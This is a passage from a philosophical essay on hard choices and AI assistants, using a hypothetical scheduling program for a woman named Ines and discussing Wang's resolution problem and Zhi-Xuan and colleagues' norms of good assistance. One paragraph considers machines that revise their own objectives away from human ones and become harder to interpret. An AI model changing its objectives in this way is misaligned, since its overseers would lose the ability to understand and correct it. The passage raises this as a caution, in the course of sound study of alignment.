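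Both are sensible ways to spell out what she wants, and they lead to different schedules. Richardson's test is coherence, meaning how well the more specific ends fit with and help explain her other commitments. If Ines works mainly to pay for her father's care, a narrower view of what work requires fits her better. That is a reason for choosing the narrower view, and it is more informative than saying that care has a weight of 0.47. But two specifications may fit her equally well, in which case coherence does not resolve the conflict.

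A program shouldn't specify Ines's ends without telling her, because specifying an end can remove part of it without her noticing. If the program defines care for her father as dinners, that may remove every conflict, but Ines may reply that the long afternoons with him were the whole point. The program could instead suggest specifications and let her accept or reject them. This takes more thought from her than choosing a schedule, but her answer would carry over to later weeks, and the program could explain its choices in terms she recognises.

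### Machines that settle the matter themselves

Wang considers whether a machine could settle a hard choice for someone. He defines *resolving* a hard choice as moving from having no preference to having one through deliberation. A coin toss or a fixed weight can select an option, but it doesn't resolve the choice in this sense. If Sartre's student had deliberated and decided to fight, he would have remade himself by doing so. People resolve hard choices by reconsidering their ends and reordering their priorities.

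Wang says that no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives in a comparable way, and calls this the *resolution problem*. Some systems modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but people design the higher-level procedures that govern these changes, and do so for their own purposes. Wang admits that he can't prove that no such technology exists and relies on expert opinion for the claim.

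Wang also describes an *untrustworthiness problem*, which arises even before anyone tries to resolve the choice. If Sartre's student had chosen at once, without finding the choice difficult, we would think something was wrong with him and hesitate to let him make important decisions for us. Wang thinks we may feel the same about a machine that never finds any choice hard.

This feeling is only weak evidence about whether the machine chooses well. A language model can produce paragraphs of apparent anguish before recommending a schedule, and readers might trust it more even though its choices are no better. But if Ines's program presents every schedule with the same confidence, she can't tell which weeks she might want to review herself. A short note saying that A was about as good would help her more than a display of hesitation.

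Wang lists three ways to handle a choice an agent has identified as hard. The agent can defer to a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve the choice by revising its own objectives. If neither of the first two is suitable in some case, that is a reason to develop machines capable of the third. Wang tentatively offers accountability as another reason. Randomising breaks the link between an agent's internal states and its actions, which partly releases the agent from responsibility. If some AI agents should answer for their choices, they would have to resolve hard ones rather than randomise. Wang calls that condition "a big 'if'", and in the meantime whoever installed the randomiser can still answer for it.

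Wang's reasons for caution are more concrete. A machine that can revise its objectives may revise them away from ours. It would only need to change its objectives within certain boundaries, but he thinks the difference between that and full autonomy may be very small. Its decisions would also become harder to interpret, because its objectives would keep changing. Some trade-offs between values may be ones that only people should make. Wang doesn't reach an overall verdict and offers these considerations as a framework for assessing future systems.

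A simpler objection applies to a program that serves one person. Even if the program resolved the choice between A and B after deliberating as seriously as any human, the new preference would be the program's. Ines would have made no commitment, and her values would be the same as before. A machine with this ability might be admirable in other ways, but alignment with Ines requires that she resolve the choice herself.

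### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would look for the answer in the norms for a good assistant rather than in Ines's preferences. Such an assistant admits that some choices are hard, doesn't presume to know what Ines wants in a new context, and recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests. It lets those values grow and change without manipulating them. It also respects other people's interests and may refuse to help harm them.

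They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When annotators compare two answers from a language model, they mostly judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, not what they personally want. Developers could likewise train assistants on judgments about good assistance, while the assistants separately learn each user's preferences.

Wang replies that the norms of a role can also conflict, so the original problem remains. Ines's case supports him. A good assistant respects her autonomy, which favours asking her about A and B, but it also respects her values, which include not being asked on Sunday nights. It gives weight to her father's interests as a third party, but it also avoids steering her life. These norms don't come with exact weights either.

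But the norms only have to cover how an assistant should behave when it can't rank A against B, which may be easier to settle than the ranking itself. An assistant could follow Ines's standing instruction about interruptions, return an acceptable schedule, tell her that the choice was close and make it simple to switch. That resolves most of the conflict between asking her and leaving her alone, without deciding how much her father matters relative to her work. Conflicts between norms will remain, but they will probably be rarer and less serious than conflicts between schedules.

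The harder question is whose norms they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should decide collectively what good assistance requires, which is reasonable where an assistant's actions affect other people. But society might decide that a good assistant always consults a daughter before reducing her father's care, and Ines might not want to be consulted. A program that consulted her anyway would meet the agreed standard but go against the one instruction about her weeks that she had never been unsure about.
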